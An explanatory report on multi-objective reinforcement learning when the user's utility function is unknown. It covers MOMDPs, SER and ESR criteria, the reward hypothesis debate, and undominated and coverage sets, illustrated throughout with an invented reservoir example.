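# Multi-objective reinforcement learning when the utility function is unknown

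## Decision problems with several rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at each step, one per objective, and somebody has to decide how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. A utility function is a rule that settles these trade-offs. Often nobody can write that rule down before training starts, so many methods produce a set of candidate behaviours for someone to choose from later.

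Water reservoirs are a common example. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir operator who wants hydroelectric power, enough water for the farmers downstream and a low risk of floods. The farmers need water in the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it through winter and spring, but a fuller reservoir is more likely to flood.

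### The model

The standard formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. It has six parts, which Hayes and colleagues write as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩:

- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
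- μ (mu) gives the probability of starting in each state.
- R is the reward function. For each step it returns a vector of d numbers, one for each of the d objectives, where d is at least 2.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Everything except R is the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), where the reward is a single number. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) treats the ordinary MDP as a MOMDP whose reward vector has length one.

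Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) built a model of the Nile basin in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*. The state consists of the month and the amount of water stored in each of four reservoirs. An action sets the percentage of water to release from each of the four dams. The agent acts once a month for 20 years, or 240 steps. Each step returns four rewards, for the irrigation deficit in Egypt, the irrigation deficit in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam and the hydropower that Ethiopia gets from its Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The three countries have a long-running dispute over the river, and it isn't obvious who could say how much a unit of one reward is worth in units of another.

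A run, meaning one execution of the task from start to finish, produces a sequence of reward vectors r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Rewards are added separately for each objective, so G is also a vector of d numbers. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Alternatives include a plain sum over a fixed number of steps and the average reward per step. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this is the designer's choice, not a property of the task.

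The return varies from run to run, because the starting state, the transitions and sometimes the agent's own choices are random. Averaging over all that randomness gives the value vector of a policy π (pi), the rule by which the agent acts:

V(π) = E[G] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], for an agent that follows π

E stands for the expected value, the average over infinitely many runs. The value vector has one entry per objective, the expected discounted total of that objective's reward. The vector also depends on μ. This hardly matters with a single reward, since a policy that is best from every state is best for any mix of starting states. But with several rewards, a change in μ can change which policies are worth keeping, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) warn in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

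### Policies, and what one reward makes unnecessary

Policies differ in whether they involve chance and in what they depend on. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and the agent picks one at random accordingly. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary policy can also depend on the time step or on the past, such as the rewards so far. "Release 20% whenever the lake is half full in July" is deterministic and stationary. It becomes stochastic if the agent releases 20% with probability 0.7 and 50% otherwise, and non-stationary if the percentage depends on how much power the plant has already produced.

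In any MDP with a single discounted reward and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, including those that use memory or chance. The value of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. Past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which option is best. Because the task has no end, the agent also faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, so remembering how it got there doesn't help. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the actions in it, and an average can't exceed its largest member (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*).

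Both arguments rely on there being a single number to maximise. With several rewards, each of them can fail.

A randomized policy can achieve trade-offs that no deterministic policy can. In an example that Feinstein and colleagues discuss, the agent chooses left or right once, at the start, and incurs costs in two objectives from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total cost is (9, 0) for going left and (0, 9) for going right, and deterministic policies can achieve only these two results. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss has an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), and no other policy lowers one of these costs without raising the other. A user who wants to balance the two costs may well prefer the coin toss.

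To show the role of time, Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. It has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9 again, repeating the first action forever gives the value vector (30, 0), repeating the second gives (0, 30), and repeating the third gives (10, 10). These are the only deterministic stationary policies. But an agent that alternates between the first two actions gets about (15.8, 14.2), which is better than (10, 10) in both objectives. Alternating is deterministic, but the agent has to keep track of which action comes next, because the state doesn't include that information.

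The best action can also depend on past rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a two-step task. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the second lets the agent choose either one. If the user wants the two objectives to have equal totals in every run, the agent has to remember the first reward.

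So the choice of policy type matters in a MOMDP, and the user may have reasons to rule some types out. Hayes and colleagues suspect that patients would object to having their medicine chosen at random. They also reject any stochastic dam policy that could empty the reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes.

### Value vectors without a ranking

Suppose a controller runs a reservoir with two objectives, power and irrigation. Five deterministic policies are available, and the table gives their value vectors. Higher is better in both columns. The numbers are invented, and all later sections use the same ones.

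| Policy | Power | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 5 |

If power were the only objective, the first column would be enough to rank all five policies, and A would come first. A single reward always gives a complete ranking, at least from a given starting point, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Two columns give only a partial ranking. B beats E in power, 8 to 3, and equals it in irrigation, so nobody who cares about these two objectives and wants more of each has a reason to choose E over B. C also beats E, in both columns. But A, B, C and D can't be ranked against each other, because power falls and irrigation rises at every step from A to D. Moving from A to B loses 2 units of power and gains 5 of irrigation. That is worthwhile only if a unit of irrigation is worth at least two fifths of a unit of power,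 which can't be determined from the table.

"The best policy" is therefore undefined in a MOMDP until someone specifies trade-offs between the rewards. More training or better estimates wouldn't help, since the ten numbers in the table are already exact.

### The utility function

The utility function u turns a vector of results into a scalar, a single number expressing how much the user likes those results. Many papers therefore call it a scalarisation function. Once u is fixed, every policy has a single score, so the ranking of policies is complete again.

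The best option in the table depends on the utility function. A user who takes the plain average of power and irrigation gets 6.5 from B, 5 each from A, C and D, and 4 from E, and so chooses B. With a weight of 0.9 on irrigation and 0.1 on power, D scores 9 and none of the others scores above 5.8. A third user might count only the worse of the two results, reasoning that a region short of either power or water is in trouble however much it has of the other. This user gets 5 from B, 4 from C, 3 from E and 0 from both A and D. The first two functions are linear, meaning that they are weighted sums of the objectives, but the third is not. The right function depends on the user and is often unknown at training time, for example because prices fluctuate or committee members disagree.

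Even a known utility function leaves one question open, which is when to apply it. The return G differs from run to run, so one can average first and then apply u, or apply u to each run and then average. The field has a name for each:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): maximise u(E[G]), the utility of the average result. Since E[G] is the value vector, this is the same as u(V(π)).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): maximise E[u(G)], the average utility of the individual results.

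Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates SER with a commuter whose navigation system picks a route every day. The commuter cares about travel time over months or years, so one slow morning hardly matters. The paper illustrates ESR with a patient choosing a treatment. The patient goes through the treatment once and lives with that one outcome, so a good average over many hypothetical repetitions doesn't help them.

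SER and ESR can rank the same options in opposite orders. Suppose a commuter scores each trip from 0 to 10 on speed and on comfort, and the utility is the lower of the two scores. Route 1 is fast but uncomfortable on half of all days, (10, 0), and slow but comfortable on the other half, (0, 10). Route 2 is (4, 4) every day. Route 1 averages (5, 5), so its utility under SER is 5, which beats route 2's 4. Under ESR, route 1 has a utility of 0 because every trip has a utility of 0, so route 2 is better with 4.

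The example also shows that repetition alone doesn't make SER the right criterion. The choice between SER and ESR depends on whether the user's satisfaction comes from the average or from each outcome. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, argue that a mixture of excellent and dreadful commutes can have an acceptable average and still be bad for the person who has to live through each day. Hayes and colleagues give the case of an employer who fines every late arrival. Arriving early on some days then can't make up for arriving late on others, so ESR applies even though the trip takes place every morning.

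When the utility function u is linear, SER and ESR give every policy the same score, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) discusses a third option, which is to apply u to the reward vector at every step and add up the results. This option also gives the same scores when u is linear. The third option suits harms that depend on one moment, such as the force of a car's impact, since many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash. When u is non-linear, all three options can favour different policies.

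SER is the most common criterion in the field, and this report uses it until the section on single runs. It also has a practical advantage. Under SER, the value vector is enough to work out a policy's utility, so the reservoir table is complete. Under ESR, the table would be incomplete because policy B's (8, 5) could come from runs that all end at (8, 5) or from runs split evenly between (16, 0) and (0, 10). A user who depends on each single run could be happy with the first version of B and refuse the second.

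## Why the utility function is treated as unknown

If the reservoir operator could write down a utility function before training, and it were a weighted sum, an engineer could merge the two rewards into one and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy. Multi-objective methods are for cases where this doesn't work. Roijers and colleagues describe three such scenarios in their survey, and Hayes and colleagues add three more. In most of these, the utility function is unknown when training starts, but for different reasons.

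### Six scenarios

Sometimes the weights become known too late to plan with them. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Both objectives can be priced, because economists can estimate the cost of lost working time and the operator has to buy credits for the pollution. But the credits trade on an open market, so their price changes constantly, and replanning a complex network every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price. This takes more computation than finding a single policy, but the operator has to do it only once, when computing power is available. After that, choosing a policy requires only the day's price. Roijers and colleagues call this the unknown weights scenario, and Hayes and colleagues call it the unknown utility function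 scenario.

The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose a unit of irrigation always sells for 1, while the price of power varies. At a power price of 0.5, policy D earns the most, with 10. At a price of 1, B earns the most, with 13. At a price of 3, A earns the most, with 30 to B's 29. An operator who has all the policies can find the best one for the current price with a few multiplications. An operator who trained only B would need a new training run whenever the price left the range from 0.625 to 2.5, where B is best.

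In the decision support scenario, nobody ever states the weights. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make the transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. One could put a number on the lost beauty by measuring how far nearby house prices fall, but they object that this forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way. Agreeing on weights is harder still for a committee, because its members have different preferences and agendas. The algorithm therefore produces the candidate policies, and the people choose one without writing down a formula. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a seriously ill patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. The patient would struggle to specify every hypothetical trade-off in advance, but can look at the available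 treatments and pick one.

Preferences can also be known now but change later, which Hayes and colleagues call the dynamic utility function scenario. In their example of military purchasing, a submarine can take more than ten years to build, and governments with other priorities may come to power in the meantime. An agent with a single policy could adapt to each new government but would perform badly while adapting, whereas an agent that has already learned a set of policies can switch at once. Switching may still be expensive because it can mean cancelling orders and retraining personnel.

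In the review and adjust scenario, users revise what they want after seeing the options or the results. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic, with pollution as one of its objectives. The users then see on a map that pollution is high around a school, so they split the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places. A set of policies helps if users only change how much they care about the existing objectives. It helps much less here, because the agent never had a separate reward for pollution near schools and has to be trained again.

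The remaining two scenarios end with one policy instead of a set. In the interactive decision support scenario, the agent learns about the user and the environment at the same time. A traveller may find it easy to say how much time and money matter but hard to say how much comfort and reliability do. During training, the agent shows the traveller possible journeys and uses the traveller's ranking of them to work out what to aim for.

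In the known utility function scenario, the function is available from the start, but special methods can still be necessary if it is non-linear. For the user who counts only the worse of the two results, a deterministic task that gives rewards of (1, 0) and then (0, 1) has a utility of 1, because the totals are (1, 1). But the worse reward at each step is 0, so adding up the worse rewards gives 0. Standard algorithms need a utility that is the sum of single-step rewards. An engineer can sometimes restore the sum by including past rewards in the state, but Roijers and colleagues warn that the number of states may then become too large to handle.

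### Tuning one reward by hand

Many engineers avoid the question by building a single reward through trial and error. For a reservoir, they might choose a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a small penalty for each step with too little irrigation. They train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until it behaves acceptably. Hayes and colleagues have five objections to this.

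One problem is that the search can miss better policies, so an acceptable policy can be far from the best available. An engineer who tries irrigation weights of 0.1 and 0.9 at the reservoir gets policies A and D, and may settle for one of them without finding out that B exists.

Whoever sets the weights also has to guess at the results. With weights of 0.3 on irrigation and 0.7 on power, B is the best policy. B is still best when the irrigation weight is doubled to 0.6, but at 0.65 the best policy is D, which doubles irrigation and produces no power. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers are left to make a decision that belongs to others, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. The engineers have to guess both what the government wants and how the agent will react to new weights. The choice of formula adds to the difficulty because it affects both which compromise is reached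 and what the preference parameters mean, as Frommann (2026) points out in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*.

A single reward also makes it hard to find out why an agent did something. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has run into a vase and destroyed it. If the robot has one merged reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have almost certainly saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or estimated it correctly but avoided a risk the owner would gladly have accepted.

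The other two objections follow from the scenarios above. A sum of rewards can't represent non-linear preferences, which include many preferences about fairness between people. An agent with a single reward also needs retraining when users change their minds.

These objections apply most strongly when an engineer stops at the first acceptable result. If the engineer instead tries the possible weights systematically, keeps every good policy and shows them all to the user, they have already adopted most of the multi-objective approach.

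Hayes and colleagues support their case with two studies of a wet clutch, a type common in off-road vehicles. The controller should make a piston press the clutch's plates together quickly and smoothly, with little loss of torque (turning force). Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) trained a control signal in a simulation of part of the process, then transferred it to a real clutch and improved it with a different reward, based on the measured torque loss. Hayes and colleagues report that the original study used a scalar reward that covered speed and smoothness only implicitly, and that its results were acceptable.

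A year later, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) returned to the task in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, comparing the range of trade-offs that several formulas for combining the objectives could reach. They used a simple search algorithm to explore the formulas' parameters. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the resulting policies were better than those from 2012.

The two studies address a real engineering task, and the second found an improvement that the first had missed. But this is only one pair of studies, and Hayes and colleagues don't say how large the improvement was or whether it held in both objectives. The second study also used formulas that merge the objectives. It supports searching through many trade-offs instead of settling on one, but it didn't test whether users are happier when they choose from a set.

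### Judging options instead of weights

The decision support scenario assumes that people are better at choosing between real options than at setting abstract weights. Roijers and colleagues claim that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder, and call this a well-understood phenomenon in decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices in a structured way. Decision analysts normally present the alternatives first and ask for preferences afterwards. Roijers and colleagues cite a 1997 textbook by Clemen, which is good evidence of how practitioners work but weaker evidence that people choose better this way. Showing that would take an experiment that gave similar people the same problem in both forms.

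The claim is plausible for a problem as small as the reservoir. It is difficult to say how much a unit of irrigation is worth, and the answer may depend on how much water the farmers already have. Choosing between 8 units of power with 5 of irrigation and 4 units of power with 6 of irrigation is more concrete. This advantage shrinks as the number of options grows. Hayes and colleagues say that selection can be fairly simple when the user can see every value vector, but that a large or continuous set requires more elaborate methods. Some of these methods again ask the user questions.

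### The case for a single reward

Some researchers think that one reward is enough for any task. The best-known form of this view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If so, every MOMDP has an equivalent problem with one reward, and multi-objective methods may look unnecessary.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), defend the related but separate hypothesis that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help. They say little about multiple objectives, but they argue that a single reward can represent weighted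 combinations of them. They also class multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and argue that solutions to such problems don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for reward vectors are more general, because they also work when the vector has only one entry, while methods for single rewards don't work for longer vectors. They add that weighted sums can miss policies that a user would want. In the reservoir table, no weights rank C first, yet a user who needs at least 6 units of irrigation and then wants as much power as possible would choose it. An agent that has seen only a merged reward also has no information to help it adapt when the goal changes.

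In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that unlimited maximisation of one quantity is dangerous, and that an agent with separate objectives can notice when it is unsure about a trade-off. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for example, the control system may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production. It could then ask a person or shut down safely, if there is time. They accept that a multi-objective design wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system. They also agree with Silver and colleagues that one reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

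The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, and they suspect that many different rewards could. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very intelligent and still be useless to a reservoir operator, who needs an agent that makes the right trade-off between power and water.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a less convincing argument from biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water depends on which one the animal lacks. However, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), though critical of the reward hypothesis, points out that a fixed function can merge several drives into one number. Such a function can also handle weights that depend on context, because the state can include the context, such as how hungry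 the animal is.

More formal work has since established when the reward hypothesis holds. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. In one such task, with two states and two actions, the agent should choose a different action in each state. Either action can be right in either state, depending on what the agent does in the other state, so no fixed reward for the individual actions captures the task.

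Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then gave a complete list of conditions. They start from a user's preferences between possible histories of the agent, including gambles over histories. A reward of this kind can represent the preferences exactly when they meet five axioms:

- Completeness: the user can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
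- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles.
- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

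The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic axioms for rational choice under risk. Multi-objective problems can violate them, as Bowling and colleagues show for problems with a constraint. The reservoir illustrates the same effect. Suppose the law requires an average of at least 5 units of irrigation, and the operator wants as much power as the law allows. The operator prefers B, with (8, 5), to A, with (10, 0), because A is illegal. Now suppose a coin toss replaces the chosen policy with D, with (0, 10), half of the time. B mixed with D averages (4, 7.5), and A mixed with D averages (5, 5). Both mixtures are legal, so the operator now prefers the one with A because it produces more power. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward can reproduce it.

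One can conclude either that the reward hypothesis is false, or that such preferences are irrational and the operator should replace the constraint with a penalty. People can disagree about completeness in a similar way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared with each other, though some people think such goals exist.

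But the approach in this report doesn't depend on whether the reward hypothesis is true. Even if a suitable reward exists, it may not be known when training starts. In the pollution example, a single reward would represent the operator's preferences perfectly, but only once the price was known. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that the numbers in a reward function have no meaning apart from the preferences they express. If so, an engineer can't get around the user's unknown preferences by writing down a reward, because the reward is only another way of stating them.

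### Asking first or solving first

Another response to an unknown utility function is to learn it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of runs and says which is better. The agent estimates a reward from these answers and trains one policy to maximise it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that this approach has achieved remarkable results in robotics and with large language models.

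The estimate usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose the better run more reliably when the difference is larger. If run 1 has a utility that is higher by x, the probability that the person prefers it is

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This gives 50% for x = 0, about 73% for x = 1 and about 95% for x = 3. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

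The model does not allow for a person who declines to choose. Someone comparing a fast drive with a safe one may think that neither is better, but also that they are not equally good. Common practice is to discard such answers. Drago and colleagues argue that these answers are informative because they show where the objectives conflict. In their version, the person can also call two runs equally good or incomparable, and the algorithm estimates a vector of rewards instead of a single reward.

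This makes the estimation harder. With two or more objectives, provably no model that treats all four answers sensibly can guarantee a convex fitting problem, in which small improvements always lead to the best solution. The algorithm may therefore get stuck on a worse one. Even a perfect estimate is a vector, so the agent still needs a set of policies or more information about the trade-offs. Asking the person first leads to a single policy only if they are willing to make the trade-offs when asked.

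The better order depends mostly on how stable the preferences are and how much computation training takes. Hayes and colleagues recommend training a single policy if the utility function is completely known and unlikely to change, and several policies if it is unknown or may change. By the same reasoning, asking first suits a single user with settled preferences who can answer questions before training. B is the best policy for any irrigation weight between 0.3 and 0.6, so if the reservoir operator is sure the weight lies in that range, there is no need to train the others. Asking first also helps when there are many objectives, because the full set of policies may be too large to compute.

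Solving first is better when the missing information is a future price, when several users want different things from the same system, or when the user can't answer well without seeing what is possible. Before training, nobody knows which combinations of power and irrigation the reservoir can deliver, so a questioner might spend an hour asking the operator about (9, 9), which no policy achieves. After training, the questions can be limited to achievable combinations. These arguments are based on effort and convenience, not on an experiment comparing solving first with asking first.

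The two plans can also be combined. Hayes and colleagues advise collecting everything known about the user's preferences before choosing an algorithm, even when the plan is to learn a set. An operator who can't give any weights may still be certain that more power and more irrigation are both desirable, which is enough to discard policy E.

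## From a class of utility functions to a set of policies

Each assumption about the user, such as the one that lets us discard policy E, rules out some utility functions. The remaining functions form the admissible class. A policy is worth keeping only if it is best for at least one function in that class.

### Two definitions

Let Π be the set of policies that the user allows, and F the admissible class. The undominated set U(F) contains every policy that is best for at least one function in F:

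U(F) = {π ∈ Π : ∃u ∈ F such that ∀π′ ∈ Π, u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′))}

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A policy that ties for first place counts as best. If F contains all linear utility functions, the undominated set of the reservoir is {A, B, D}. A is best when the irrigation weight is 0, B when it is 0.5 and D when it is 1. No weight makes C or E best.

The undominated set can contain more policies than anyone needs. A coverage set CS is a subset of U(F) that still holds a best policy for every function in the class:

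∀u ∈ F, ∃π ∈ CS such that ∀π′ ∈ Π, u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′))

Because "for every" comes before "there is", the policy can depend on the utility function. Reversing the order would require one policy that is best for every function. The reservoir has no such policy, because only A is best at weight 0 and only D is best at weight 1. With an ordinary single reward, F contains one function, so the order makes no difference and one policy is enough.

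A coverage set exists only if every function in the class has a best policy. Rodriguez-Soto points out that a function may have no best policy even when there are finitely many states and actions.

### What an assumption removes

Someone who assumes nothing about the user's utility function can't discard any policy. The class then includes a constant function, which gives every result the same utility. Every policy is optimal under this function, so the undominated set is all of Π.

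If the class contained only the constant function, any one of the five reservoir policies would be enough, because the user would be indifferent among them. But a class without restrictions also includes a function that is 1 at (3, 5) and 0 everywhere else. Only E is best for that function, so every coverage set must include E. A similar function exists for every other value vector, so even the smallest coverage set needs one policy per distinct value vector. Roijers and colleagues warn that computing the values of all these policies is likely to be intractable in a problem of realistic size.

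Stronger assumptions leave fewer of the five policies:

| Assumption about the user | Undominated set |
|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E |
| Utility is strictly increasing | A, B, C, D |
| Utility is linear, with both weights above 0 | A, B, D |
| Utility is linear, with an irrigation weight from 0.3 to 0.6 | B |

Each row narrows the class in the row above, and no row adds a policy. In general, narrowing the class never adds a policy to the undominated set, because a policy that is best for some function in the narrower class is best for the same function in the wider class. An existing coverage set also remains sufficient when the class narrows, although some of its policies may no longer be best for any function and can be removed.

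The undominated set also depends on which policies the user allows, as Rădulescu and colleagues note, because removing a policy from Π can bring another one into the set. Suppose the operator rules out B because it lets the lake fall too low for the ferry. At equal weights, C then ties with A and D for first place, so the undominated set for linear utility becomes {A, C, D}.

C is best only at a weight of 0.5, where A and D are just as good, so both {A, D} and {A, C, D} are coverage sets. Similarly, if another release schedule also produced (10, 0), the undominated set would contain both schedules, but a coverage set would need only one of them.

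The undominated set is unique because its test compares each policy with every policy in Π, regardless of which ones are kept. A coverage set may not be unique, because whether it needs one of the two schedules depends on whether it already contains the other. Ideally an algorithm would find the smallest coverage set, but Roijers and colleagues caution that this may be harder than finding one that is only smaller than the undominated set.

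Dropping C is harmless only if utility is linear. Without B, a user who judges a policy only by the worse of its two results would want C, and an operator who kept only {A, D} could not offer it.

### Deriving the set or starting from the Pareto front

Roijers and colleagues call this way of constructing the set the utility-based approach. They argue that someone eventually has to choose one policy to run, and that this choice applies a utility function even if it exists only in the user's head. The algorithm should therefore provide a best policy for every utility function the user might have. The axiomatic approach instead assumes that the solution is the Pareto front, which contains all policies whose value vectors are not dominated by that of any other policy. In the reservoir example, these are policies A, B, C and D.

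The two approaches lead to the same policies when one knows only that more of each objective is better. In that case, the utility-based approach justifies using the Pareto front. The results differ when more information is available. For example, if the operator sells both power and irrigation water at market prices, revenue is a weighted sum and C is unnecessary, but an algorithm that looks for the Pareto front will still spend time on C.

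Hayes and colleagues object that the Pareto front is typically too large, and that much of the effort may go into policies with very low utility for the actual user. They recommend that designers use their information about the user and the types of policy they allow to work out what kind of set they need before choosing an algorithm.

The axiom also makes an assumption about the user. Suppose a contract pays for 3 units of power and heavily fines the operator for any surplus. E could then be the best policy even though it isn't on the Pareto front. In practice this objection is minor, because the designer could redefine the objective as power delivered under the contract. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a utility function that violates the assumption without a highly unnatural notion of reward.

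The main advantage of the axiomatic approach is that it requires little knowledge of the user. *MOMAland* (2024), which presents test problems with several agents and objectives, describes it as a possible fallback when no information about the agents' utilities is available. But many more combinations of policies could then be optimal.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the utility-based approach the more prevalent one, but object that it requires a utility function that the user knows in advance and can write as a formula. The objection is fair for methods in which the user enters a weight vector and gets back a policy. But deriving a set of policies requires only a class of utility functions, and in the decision support scenario the user never writes down a formula. The objection is stronger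 for research on algorithms, because benchmark tasks often have no real user whose utility function one could specify. For this reason, Teoh and colleagues mostly use a measure based on the Pareto front when they test whether trained agents can cope with changes in their environment.

Vamplew and colleagues extend the utility-based approach to problems with only one reward, where the utility function can express, for example, an attitude to risk.

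### What a set is worth

Training three policies usually costs more than training one. To estimate what the operator gets in return, suppose that utility is linear and that the irrigation weight w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The utilities of the three policies are then

- A: 10(1 − w) + 0w = 10 − 10w
- B: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- D: 0(1 − w) + 10w = 10w

If the operator has to commit to one policy before learning w, a natural choice is the one with the highest average utility. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) applies the same rule to recommending items to a user whose tastes are uncertain. With linear utility, a policy's average utility is its utility at the average weight, which is 0.5 here. The operator therefore chooses B, whose average utility is 6.5.

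If the operator learns w first, they can run whichever policy is best for it. A is best up to w = 2/7 (about 0.29), B from there to w = 8/13 (about 0.62), and D above that. The average utility is the area under the highest of the three lines:

∫₀¹ max(10 − 10w, 8 − 3w, 10w) dw ≈ 2.45 + 2.19 + 3.11 = 7.75

The three terms are the areas for A, B and D. Waiting raises the average from 6.5 to 7.75, about 19%. Most of the gain comes from users who care a lot about irrigation, since D beats B by 5 at weight 1, while A beats B by only 2 at weight 0.

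The gain comes entirely from what the operator learns about w before running a policy. An operator who learns nothing about w would choose B even with all three policies available, and would still average 6.5.

Partial information can help almost as much as full information. Suppose the operator learns only whether w is above or below 0.5. If it is below, the average weight is 0.25, and A averages 7.5 while B averages 7.25. If it is above, the average weight is 0.75, and D averages 7.5 while B averages 5.75. The operator averages 7.5 either way, so a yes-or-no answer adds 1 of the 1.25 units that full information would add.

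This operator never runs B, even though B is the best single policy. If the operator can keep only two policies and will learn w exactly, {A, D} is the best pair, with an average of 7.5, compared with 7.46 for {B, D} and 6.79 for {A, B}.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) calls this average the expected utility of selection, because it is the expected utility of the option a user would pick from the set. The paper recommends steps that people can take to overturn an unfavourable automated decision. Its algorithm builds the set of options to show one at a time, always adding the option that raises the expected utility of selection the most. If users choose without error, the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected utility of selection of the best set of the same size. In the reservoir example, the same procedure would choose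 B and then D, which gives 7.46, within 1% of the best pair.

All these averages assume that a unit of utility means the same at every weight. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on how one represents each function. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for that function, but it changes how much the function counts in the average.

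Suppose the irrigation weight is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. B then has the highest average utility, 6.5. Dividing each function by its weight on power gives power a weight of 1 and irrigation a weight of 0.25 or 4. Each function still ranks the policies as before, but D now has the highest average utility, 21.25 compared with 18.6 for B. If the weights are prices and the price of power is fixed at 1, the new scale is correct because it measures revenue. But if the weights represent two people with different tastes, their preferences among the policies don't determine which scale to use.

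The coverage set avoids this problem because it depends only on which policy is best for each utility function, so it requires neither a common scale nor probabilities. Rescaling can change how much the operator gains by waiting, but the gain is never negative as long as waiting itself does no harm.

### Choosing one policy for the worst case

An operator who has to commit now may have no idea how likely each weight is. The same difficulty occurs in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent watches demonstrations and infers which reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Many rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) divides existing methods into those that pick one of these rewards arbitrarily, those that average over them and those that prepare for the worst case. At the reservoir, an engineer who arbitrarily picked an irrigation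 weight of 1 would train D, which is worthless to a user who cares only about power.

The maximin criterion selects the policy with the highest worst-case utility. If any weight from 0 to 1 is possible, the worst weight for each policy is the one that puts everything on its weaker objective. B therefore guarantees 5, C guarantees 4, E guarantees 3, and A and D guarantee nothing, so B is again the best choice.

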